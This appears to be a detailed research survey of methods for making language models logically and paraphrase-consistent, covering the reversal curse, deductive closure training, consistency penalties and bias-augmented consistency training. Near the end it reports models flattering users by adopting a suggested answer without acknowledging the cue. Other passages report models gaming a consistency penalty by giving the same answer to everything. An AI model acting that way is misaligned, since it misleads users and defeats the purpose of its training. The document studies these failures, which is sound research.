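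The researchers invented people so that no model could already have read about them, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. They also included 30 facts in both orders, so that the model might learn that such facts can be reversed.

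| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Meta's Llama-7B and smaller versions of GPT-3 failed in the same way, as did models trained on a dataset more than ten times as large.

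The paraphrases failed for much the same reason that narrow edits do. They taught the model to recognise each fact in many wordings, but always in the same order, either name before description or description before name. The 30 facts given in both orders are more informative about transfer because they were direct examples of the implication. GPT-3 still did not apply it to the other facts.

When a prompt contains the sentence "A is B", the models can infer "B is A" and answer a question that requires it. As a possible explanation, Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step makes B more likely after A, and may change how the model represents A, but does not reward the model for being able to produce A from B.

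They found a similar pattern for real people. When they asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models without such training had the same weakness.

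The tests count every failure to reverse a fact as an error, but only some of these failures are contradictions. A model that names Cruise's mother contradicts itself if it then names someone else as her son, whereas declining to answer only leaves a gap.

### Training on both orders

If the reversal curse comes from predicting text in one direction, a different training objective should weaken it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model family trained with a different objective. After fine-tuning on facts that put the name first, GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions, while Llama answered none. Fine-tuning Llama with a modified objective raised its accuracy by about 70 points.

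*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the training objective but trains models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order. Names stay intact, so a reversed sentence about Cruise's birth begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "was Cruise". The reversed text is almost like a second language to the model, and what the model learns from it can help it in ordinary English.

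Golovneva and colleagues first tried this on pairs of made-up names. The training set contained all the pairs in one direction and half of them in the other, and the test covered the missing half. Ordinary training scored 0%, although the training set contained thorough evidence that every relation could be reversed. Training on reversed text scored 100% when the words within each name kept their original order. Reversing those words too lowered accuracy to 95.8% for two-word names and 2.0% for five-word names.

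The model also did well on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Given all six facts about someone, it recalled the full name 99.0% of the time, compared with 0% after ordinary training, but given only a birth date, it still scored 0%. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other facts, so the model seems to have associated the name with the whole set of facts rather than with each one.

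The gains were much smaller for real celebrities. A model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity child of a given parent on the first try 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. With ten tries, the figures were 10.4% and 3.9%.

Training on reversed text largely removes the need to infer "B is A" from "A is B", because the training data puts B before A for every fact, including the ones in the test, though never in normal English. This is useful but covers only one kind of implication. For example, training on "Zendaya was raised in the US" in reverse does not teach a model to reject the claim that she was raised in Scotland.

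Researchers are still studying the problem. In 2026, *Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Transformers* argued that a model may sometimes contain a reversed fact that is hard to retrieve through ordinary text generation, and proposed adding a mechanism to read it out.

### Deductive closure training

Because models can draw inferences from a sentence in the prompt, they can also write their own implied training examples. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, developed a method for this and tested it on Llama-2-7B. It starts from a set of seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself. The model writes statements that each seed implies and statements that contradict it, and estimates the probability that each one is true. A program then chooses the most probable set of labels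 that contains no contradiction:

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

Here r_j is a statement, t_j is its label ("true" or "false"), and c(T) is 1 if the set of labels is consistent and 0 otherwise. Finally, developers fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true. When the task is to judge claims, they also train it to reject those labelled false.

The method can correct the model's judgment of a seed statement. One seed in the paper is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives this a probability of 0.6, an implied statement (the UK is famous for country music) 0.3, and a contradicting one (country music originated in the United States) 0.8. If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradicting one false, and the probability of these labels is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is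 false, the other two can take their most likely labels, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. This is higher, so the program labels the seed false.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite gold labels, such as the two about where Zendaya grew up. Llama generated all the seeds. The researchers report how often Llama labeled both claims true, how often it labeled both correctly, and its accuracy. The earlier formula gives the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, which here are the pairs where both claims got the same label. Subtracting the "both true" share leaves the "both false" share, which is not in the paper.

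| Training | Both called true | Both called false | Both judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 63.2 |
| Seeds only | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 72.2 |
| Contradicting statements | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 72.0 |
| Implied and contradicting statements | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 73.0 |

The paper measures incoherence by how often the model calls both claims in a pair true, and by that measure the method worked well. But after training, Llama also called both claims false much more often, so the share of pairs with the same verdict fell only from 52.8% to 46.8%. Calling both false need not be a contradiction, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but one of the two verdicts is wrong in every such pair. Part of the apparent gain in coherence therefore comes from Llama rejecting more claims.

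Training on the seeds alone also worked nearly as well as the full method. On this test, the logical step raised the share of pairs judged correctly by about two points, or five pairs out of 250.

The method made a larger difference on the reversal curse, where the researchers used the training facts as seeds. They kept the general prompt from the previous experiment, without any instruction to reverse facts.

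| Facts in training | Reversed questions, ordinary fine-tuning | Reversed questions, deductive closure training |
|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 2.2 | 48.3 |
| Name, then description | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Description, then name | 3.0 | 15.7 |

A rival method, which fine-tunes a model to behave as if the new fact were in its prompt, scored higher on the middle row (27.0%) but lost almost 30 points on questions in the original order. Akyürek and colleagues say the problem is far from solved.

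Longer chains of implication were harder. A model trained on the news that the UK has a new prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. After ten such updates, models given ordinary fine-tuning answered 0.7% of these questions correctly, while those given the best version of deductive closure training answered 41.7% correctly. After 1,000 updates, the figures were 4.1% and 15.4%. The ten-update results are uncertain because they rest on about 30 questions per run, but the drop from 41.7% to 15.4% is large.

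### Adding inferences to the fine-tuning data

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting the whole training set in the prompt. On reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model chose the right name almost every time when the facts were in the prompt, and almost never after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it chose wrong names that it had learned to produce in training.

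They then had a model write inferences from the facts and added these to the fine-tuning data. In one prompt, they asked for rephrasings and consequences of a single sentence. In another, they supplied all the training documents and asked what followed from one of them combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well on the reversed questions as putting the facts in the prompt.

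This result is much better than the one from deductive closure training, but the tests differ. Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a choice between four names, while Akyürek and colleagues required the exact answer from Llama-2-7B, a weaker model. The prompts also differ. Lampinen and colleagues' prompt for single sentences includes worked examples of reversal, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In effect, the researchers specified the rule in advance, and the model applied it to every fact before training.

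Lampinen and colleagues ran a larger test, which gives a better idea of the limits. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the words with nonsense ones, so "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". The wrong answers were true of something else in the dataset, so the model could not pick out the right one by its wording.

Adding inferences to the training data improved performance on reversed facts and on syllogisms, such as concluding that gruds are warm-blooded because they are abmes and abmes are warm-blooded. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only the larger group they belong to, so the model had to infer their other properties from that group. Performance on these questions stayed low even with the whole training set in the prompt, and the added inferences can include only what a model is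 able to infer.

Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts in this dataset, unlike on the isolated facts about celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help the model infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can more easily link eagles to birds. The reversal curse may therefore be less severe for well-documented subjects. All of these results come from two Gemini 1.5 models, and the researchers leave it to future work to test newer models that reason before answering.

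### Training on logical constraints

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, returned to penalties, with a loss that works for any rule in propositional logic. Their models, called LoCo-LMs, learn from a list of facts and a list of constraints. For each constraint, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy it. Suppose being a flower implies being mortal, and the model gives probabilities p₁ to "a daffodil is a flower" and p₂ to "a daffodil is mortal". Only accepting the first statement and rejecting the second breaks the rule, so

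$$L = -\log\,[1 - p_1(1 - p_2)]$$

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4, the chance of a violation is 0.54 and the loss is about 0.78. Unlike Asai and Hajishirzi's transitive penalty, this loss never penalizes high confidence in the conclusion. But a model could also reduce it to zero by assigning zero probability to the statement that daffodils are flowers. One version of the constraint prevents this by fixing the first statement to its known truth value. If that value is "true", the loss is low only when the model accepts both statements, so the constraint also labels the conclusion as true.

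The training facts covered seven entities in a dataset called BeliefBank. The test used 12,636 facts about 85 entities, with the same general implications, such as that every bird is an animal. This tested the model on held-out facts. The researchers could also hold out rules by training on one constraint and testing on others. The contrapositive here is the step from "an albatross is not a living thing" to "an albatross is not an organism". All scores run from 0 to 1, and those outside the first column measure whether Llama-2-7B's answers are consistent with each other.

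| Training | Facts (F1) | Implication | Contrapositive | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Negation constraint | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Implication constraint | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Both constraints | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Training on the implication constraint transferred extremely well to new facts. Calanzone and colleagues attribute their method's success partly to the similarity between the training and test facts. Training on one constraint transferred poorly to others and sometimes reduced consistency on them. After training on implication, the model gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation 99% of the time, as it would if it ignored the word "not". Training on negation lowered consistency on implication from 0.45 to 0.14.

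Training on both the negation and implication constraints gave the best overall result and also raised the score for the contrapositive. The contrapositive was not a separate constraint, but it follows from the other two, because a model that always gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values and never violates an implication must also satisfy the contrapositive.

The training did not always carry over to different answer words. The scores in the table are averages over four pairs of answer words. After training on negation, the model scored 0.92 on negation when it had to answer "true" or "false" and 1.00 with "yes" or "no", but 0.01 with "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.00 with "right" or "wrong". After training on both constraints, the scores varied much less, from 0.76 to 0.91.

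In a separate experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on the properties of six general classes, such as dogs and cars, and tested it on 432 more specific kinds that should inherit them. The score for facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and the score for implication from 0.63 to 0.80, but consistency on the contrapositive fell from 0.84 to 0.59, even though the training included both constraints.

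They also applied the BeliefBank models to EntailmentBank, a set of scientific explanations in which several statements together imply another. The model trained on implication scored 0.98 out of 1, which the paper presents as generalisation to unseen constraints of the same type. The score is weak evidence for that, because all the test statements are true and a model that accepts every statement never breaks an implication. This model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none, and its other answers were invalid. When the answers were "true" and "false" instead, it accepted 93% of the statements.

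Yadla (2026) described a related method in *Enforcing Logical Invariance in Large Language Models via Symmetry Pair Training*. A program applies five logical rules to problems from two reasoning datasets, FOLIO and ProofWriter, to produce pairs of prompts that are worded differently but logically equivalent. The training loss then penalises differences between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. For Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, contradictions fell by 19 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of overall accuracy. The larger but now outdated GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in about 30% of cases.

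The paper's abstract doesn't mention any rule or set of facts that Yadla held out of training, so the reduction is evidence of consistency only under the five rules that produced the pairs. Yadla also compared the model with ordinary fine-tuning, rather than with a model trained on the same pairs without the penalty. When Asai and Hajishirzi made the latter comparison in their own experiments, they found that the added questions had produced most of the improvement.

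## Penalising different answers to paraphrases

A paraphrase is the simplest kind of implied question because it must get the same answer as the original. Developers can train on paraphrases without an answer key by asking a model the same question in two wordings and penalising any difference between the answers, whether or not either is right. Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT in 2021, and other researchers have since tried similar methods on models that write out their answers. One weakness is that a model can also reduce the penalty by ignoring the question and giving the same answer every time.

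### ParaRel

Elazar and colleagues first built a test, ParaRel, with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "X was born in Y", "X is native to Y" and "X is a Y-born person" express the same relation. The researchers started with one pattern per relation from an earlier test and added correct paraphrases from an automatically built collection. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences linking known pairs of names, and wrote further patterns themselves. Graduate students checked a sample of 156 paraphrases and accepted 95.5%.

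A program fills in X, and the model supplies Y. Without restrictions, BERT might complete "Homeland originally aired on" with "TV", which is reasonable but doesn't name a network. The researchers therefore let the model choose only among answers that are correct for at least one X in that relation's data. This makes the test easier, so the model would probably be less consistent without the restriction. They measured consistency as pairwise agreement on the 31 relations that have a single right answer for each X.

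| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 | 63.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 | 60.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 | 58.8 |

BERT-large answered about two thirds of the questions correctly in at least one wording, but fewer than a third correctly in every wording. It correctly gave Amsterdam as the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw when the sentence used "was born in", but answered Madagascar with "is native to" and Luxembourg with "-born person". Its consistency varied by relation, from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners.

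RoBERTa does better than BERT on many language tasks but was less consistent here. Elazar and colleagues suggest that this is because Wikipedia made up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, and other sources may contradict Wikipedia. They also tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text, and here too a more consistent model could be less accurate. A small version trained on a million words or word pieces was 37.1% consistent and 11.2% accurate, while a larger one trained on a hundred million was 31.5% consistent and 22.1% accurate.

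### The penalty in numbers

Training changes a model in small steps, so it needs a loss that changes gradually. A model's top answer switches abruptly from one network to another. Elazar and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that the model assigns to all the allowed answers. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Its value depends on which set comes first, so they add the two directions together:

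$$L_c = \sum_{n<m}\left[D(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n)\right], \qquad D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Here Qₙ is the set of probabilities for wording n, a stands for each allowed answer, and the first sum covers every pair of wordings. The penalty is zero when the probabilities match exactly across wordings.

Suppose the only allowed answers for *Seinfeld* are NBC, which is right, and ABC. The probabilities below are invented.

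| NBC, wording 1 | NBC, wording 2 | Top answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | NBC, ABC | 0.717 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | NBC, ABC | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | NBC, NBC | 0.889 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | ABC, ABC | 0 |

In the first row, the two divergences are 0.335 and 0.382, for a total of 0.717. As with Asai and Hajishirzi's penalty for symmetric questions, training can reduce this total by lowering the 0.80 as well as by raising the 0.40, and the model in the last row incurs no penalty for being wrong twice. The penalty is also only a rough measure of whether the answers agree. It is almost zero in the second row, where the answers conflict, and highest in the third, where they agree.

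The full loss adds BERT's original training task, masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words in a text:

$$L = \lambda L_c + L_{\text{MLM}}$$

The constant λ weights the penalty. The text for the second part came from the same patterns as the penalty, and this text worked better than ordinary Wikipedia text.

### Three relations in training, 25 in the test

Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base on three relations: a work's original language, the network that first showed a programme, and what a thing is named after. They used three more relations to choose settings and tested on the remaining 25. They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows roughly what share of the answers that were right in the standard wording were also right in every paraphrase.

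| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Right in every wording | Share of right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 | 60% |
| Full method | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 | 70% |
| No penalty | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 | 66% |
| Penalty on the whole vocabulary | 46.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 | 67% |
| No language modelling | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 | 54% |

The full method raised consistency by 5.8 points and accuracy by 1.8 points on relations that the model had not trained on. Further training without the penalty accounts for 2.7 points of the consistency gain and 1.3 points of the accuracy gain, which leaves about 3 points of consistency for the penalty itself. The researchers found the improvement over BERT without further training statistically significant, but they report no such test against the model trained without the penalty.

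The test used new relations but probably familiar kinds of rewording. Of 100 ParaRel pairs the researchers classified, 41 replaced a word with a synonym and 10 changed the tense, and such changes can occur in any relation. The result is therefore good evidence of transfer to new facts and relations, but it provides little evidence about transfer to new kinds of paraphrase.

The benefit did not transfer to a different task. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned their more consistent model on the SQuAD reading questions, then tested it on the original questions and a paraphrased set. It did about as well as ordinary BERT on both. The second round of fine-tuning may have undone the effect, or finding an answer in a paragraph may depend on different abilities from recalling a fact. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

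### Consistency by ceasing to answer

Without language modelling, BERT's consistency rose to 80.8%, by far the highest of any trained version. Its accuracy fell to 16.9%, well below the 24.4% a model would get on these relations by always giving the most common answer. It also kept the smallest share of its right answers when the wording changed. When its answers agreed, then, they must mostly have been wrong.

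The penalty compares only the outputs for two wordings of a question, regardless of what the question was. The easiest way to make those outputs match is to make them depend less on the input, and a model that produces the same probabilities for every question has a penalty of zero. Elazar and colleagues describe the language-modelling loss as a safeguard against forgetting. They do not list the answers the model gave without that loss, so the model's exact behaviour in that case can only be inferred.

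Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, observed the collapse directly when they trained Google's MedGemma-4B to give the same answer to reworded yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They first used the same two-sided KL penalty as the only term in the loss. Within one pass over the training data, the model was answering "Yes" to every question. It was perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing, because half of the test questions had the answer "yes".

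They then added a loss for wrong answers to either wording and trained on 500 labelled pairs. The share of questions on which a paraphrase reversed the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4% (from 23 to 7 of 158). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On X-rays from a Spanish dataset not used in training, reversals also fell, though by less, from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. These comparisons are with the model before this training, not with one trained on the same labels without the penalty. BERT's results on ParaRel suggest that such a model might have improved too.

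An all-correct score exposes this kind of collapse. *Hallucination-R1*, for instance, uses one to test Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning it on deliberately difficult paraphrases.

### Larger models and retrieval

Models have improved on ParaRel without a penalty for inconsistent answers. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, tested two alternatives, making the model larger and letting it look things up. They first removed duplicates from the data, where the same name had two listed answers. For example, the SNES-CD, a games console, was listed as both a Sony and a Nintendo product. They also dropped the relation for official languages because it had too many duplicates.

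Their main comparison is between Meta's LLaMA models and Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 passages from Wikipedia before it answers.

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 60 | 48 | 29 |
| LLaMA 7B | 67 | 67 | 36 |
| LLaMA 65B | 71 | 75 | 43 |
| Atlas-base, no retrieval | 60 | 41 | 24 |
| Atlas-base | 74 | 80 | 42 |
| Atlas-large | 77 | 81 | 47 |

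A ninefold increase in size made LLaMA 4 points more consistent. Atlas-base was slightly more consistent than the largest LLaMA, with 330 million parameters, about a 200th as many. Most of its advantage seems to come from retrieval, since Atlas did no better than BERT without it, although Atlas had not been adapted to work without retrieval. Retrieval probably helps because different wordings of a question lead to similar passages. Hagström and colleagues found that Atlas gave more consistent answers when its retrieved passages were more consistent. Accuracy rose along with consistency in all of these comparisons, so the models were not simply giving uniform answers.

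Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from ParaRel itself. Its patterns produce awkward sentences such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and all the models were less consistent on these. The allowed answers also overlap, so the test counts a model as inconsistent if it gives Glasgow as a birthplace for one wording and Scotland for another, even though both can be true.

### Fine-tuning models that write their answers

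The usual approach with a generative model is to fine-tune it on several wordings of a question, each paired with the same right answer. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, did this with reworded instructions. They then trained the model to prefer the better of several similar responses, using its own judgments as the reward.

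Four studies from 2025 used different training signals:

- Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, had GPT-4 paraphrase questions and pick an answer to each paraphrase from a list that included the known right answer. They fine-tuned smaller models on the results.
- Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, shuffled the premises of reasoning problems and added irrelevant ones, keeping the right answer as the target.
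- Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, used no right answers. They trained the model towards the answer that it gave in most wordings.
- Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to restate each multiple-choice question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option still fits before answering.

The tests differed just as much.

| Method | Wordings in the test | Questions in the test | Accuracy |
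|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Guidance | Same four ways of rewording | New questions, and three new datasets | Slightly higher in a human check, much lower on GSM8K mathematics |
| Shuffled premises | Same kinds of change, with up to 40 irrelevant premises instead of 4 | New problems from the same templates | Far higher when premises were out of order |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | New formats on four datasets | New datasets as well as the training ones | Higher on most datasets |
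| RoParQ | Same two paraphrasing models | New questions from the same benchmark | Higher in five of six comparisons |

### How much did the paraphrases add?

Raj and colleagues report that their models became more than twice as consistent, as measured by a classifier that predicts whether one answer entails another. When they trained all of Llama 3 8B's parameters, its score rose from 21.6 to 53.1. But ordinary fine-tuning without the guided paraphrases reached 50.1, so the new method contributed only 3 points of the 31.5-point gain.

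It is also unclear how much of the increase reflects agreement about facts. Fine-tuning can make answers more alike in length and style, and a classifier may then find entailment more often. Raj and colleagues recognised this risk and had people label answers as right or wrong. For Llama 2 7B, the share of pairs with two right answers rose slightly, from 32.6% to 34.7%, as did accuracy, from 49.9% to 53.1%. However, this version was trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, and its consistency score had risen much less, from 21.8 to 26.5, than those of the models whose scores doubled. People did not label answers from those models.

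Training on TruthfulQA made the fully fine-tuned models clearly more consistent on three other question sets, while the LoRA versions improved slightly or got slightly worse. When the researchers rewrote TruthfulQA questions to be deliberately misleading, Llama 3 with LoRA scored 37.1 after training on the paraphrases, compared with 37.5 for the untrained model.

The gains from shuffling premises are much larger. Yao and colleagues used arithmetic problems that give the values of some quantities and the rules for computing others. Ordinary training data lists the premises in the order the solution needs them. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on extra examples that reordered the steps of the answer but left the question unchanged. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

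| Order of premises in the test | Ordinary training | Reordered answers | Shuffled premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the solution | 77.6 | 79.6 | 80.8 |
| Random | 43.8 | 44.1 | 80.0 |
| Reverse | 37.8 | 32.9 | 80.8 |

Training on the reordered answers barely helped on random orders and hurt performance on reversed ones, so extra training examples alone do not explain the result. The model trained on shuffled premises also did better than the others when a problem contained up to ten times as many irrelevant premises as in training. The method clearly worked on the kinds of change in the training data. However, the researchers left paraphrasing to future work, so the study does not show whether a model that has learned to ignore the order of premises also becomes less sensitive to their wording. Training on shuffled premises hurt the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, whose accuracy on the hardest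 problems with premises in the usual order fell from 23.0% to 11.5%.

### Choosing test questions by one model's failures

Choi had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase questions from four benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B then answered the original question and both paraphrases eight times each, with the options in a different order each time. Choi kept a question only if Llama answered it perfectly in just one or two of the three wordings.

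The published consistency score is a logarithm. The table converts it back into the average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, in percentage points, so lower is better. Each cell gives the results before and after training.

| Model | General accuracy | General variation | Maths accuracy | Maths variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
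| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Llama improved the most, but Choi had chosen the questions because Llama answered them inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them, because some of its original failures were near-ties. The selection did not depend on Mistral or Qwen, so their results are a fairer measure. They improved by 2.0 and 0.7 points on general questions, while Mistral became less consistent on mathematics. Choi compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so even these gains may come partly from exposure to similar questions.

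### Majority votes as labels

Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer some wordings of a question correctly and others wrongly. In these cases the majority answer is often right, and Hejabi and colleagues use it in place of the gold label. If Qwen2.5-3B classifies one sentence as entailing another in 10 of 15 prompt formats, they train it to give that answer in all 15. They skip any question for which no answer appears in more than half the formats. A second loss pulls the probabilities in the less confident formats towards those in the most confident ones.

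They compared this with swarm distillation, an earlier method, similar to the ParaRel penalty, that makes the probabilities for different formats match. This pulls them all towards their average, including the wrong ones. The table gives the average change over 11 datasets.

| Training signal | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the other formats (swarm distillation) | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Majority answer | +11.7 | +8.4 |
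| Majority answer and second loss | +11.6 | +8.9 |

The majority labels produced all the gain in agreement. The second loss, the part that resembles a consistency penalty, raised F1 by half a point but did not improve agreement.

Voting depends on the model being right more often than not. Otherwise, training can reinforce its mistakes. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, training raised the model's agreement with itself from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered its F1 from 11.5 to 10.0.

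Hejabi and colleagues also ran the best tests of transfer among the 2025 studies. When they trained on five or ten formats and tested on five others, both agreement and F1 improved. They then trained on each of eight datasets and tested on the ten others. Agreement rose in 64 of the 80 combinations, by 7.5 points on average, and F1 rose in 74. They excluded three datasets from training because the method had worked poorly on them, which probably raises the averages. Some combinations also pair closely related datasets, such as different rounds of the same inference dataset.

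### Results from 2026

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested transfer to less familiar tasks, comparing several training methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets, covering tasks such as summarisation and topic classification, and tested them on the 11 datasets that Hejabi and colleagues used. Here the test tasks, such as natural language inference, did not occur in training.

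Mixing several wordings of each prompt into the training data gave the highest accuracy. Adding a penalty for different output probabilities made the models more consistent on tasks like those in training, but not on unseen tasks. A method that aligns the model's internal representations of different wordings had the same problem. The results may differ from those of Flip-Flop Consistency because that method uses a vote instead of a penalty, or because the test tasks here were less similar to the training tasks.

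Sadrieh also found a possible reason why training on many wordings works less well than it might. Each wording produces a different change to each of the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. Two new methods address this by averaging, for each parameter, only the changes in the direction that most wordings produce. On the two smallest models, where training updated all the parameters, this nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. This is the most promising result on unseen tasks, but it has yet to be shown for larger models trained in the same way.

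Other researchers use reinforcement learning to reward agreement. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a response for sharing words with the responses to other paraphrases of the same question. It omits the accuracy reward for open-ended questions because they have no single right answer, but empty, uniform responses would be hardest to notice on these questions. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) also rewards informative responses, to discourage generic ones. However, its consistency reward compares how much information two responses contain, so two equally detailed responses could contradict each other and still earn it.

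When training already rewards correct answers, an extra reward for agreement may add little. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), such a reward changed consistency on relations held out of training by no more than changing the random seed did (1.3 to 2.8 points). *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar result for a penalty on a small classifier of user requests. With the penalty, consistency fell from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 58.8% on another. That study made its altered examples by swapping, deleting and repeating words, which can damage a sentence, so they may have been poor substitutes for paraphrases. The classifier's ordinary training also grouped requests with the same label together, so the penalty could add little.

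## Training chat models to ignore irrelevant cues

A penalty for answering two paraphrases differently treats both answers alike, so a model can reduce the penalty by making the better answer worse. With irrelevant cues, training can instead move one answer toward the other. If a user's opinion shifts a model's answer, the answer it gives without the opinion is usually better, so researchers can use that as the training target. They call this consistency training and have used it mainly against sycophancy.

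### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about oil spills.

1. The researchers give GPT-3.5 the question with no cue, which is called the *clean prompt*. The model reasons that oil spills usually reduce the availability of nutrients and picks answer A.
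2. They save this reasoning and answer as the target.
3. They add a cue that favours B, such as a remark that the user thinks B is right. GPT-3.5 now argues that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, and picks B. Its reasoning doesn't mention the cue.
4. They fine-tune the model to produce the text saved in step 2 in response to the prompt from step 3.

If y is the saved response and x̃ is the prompt with the cue, the loss is

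$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to the response. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and only the pairing of prompt and response is new. Giving one answer to every question would not reduce it, because the saved answers differ from question to question. The method needs no answer key, but if the saved answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

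Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever the user suggests. They also used GPT-4 to write 64 rewordings of the cue, and half of their training data consisted of ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses.

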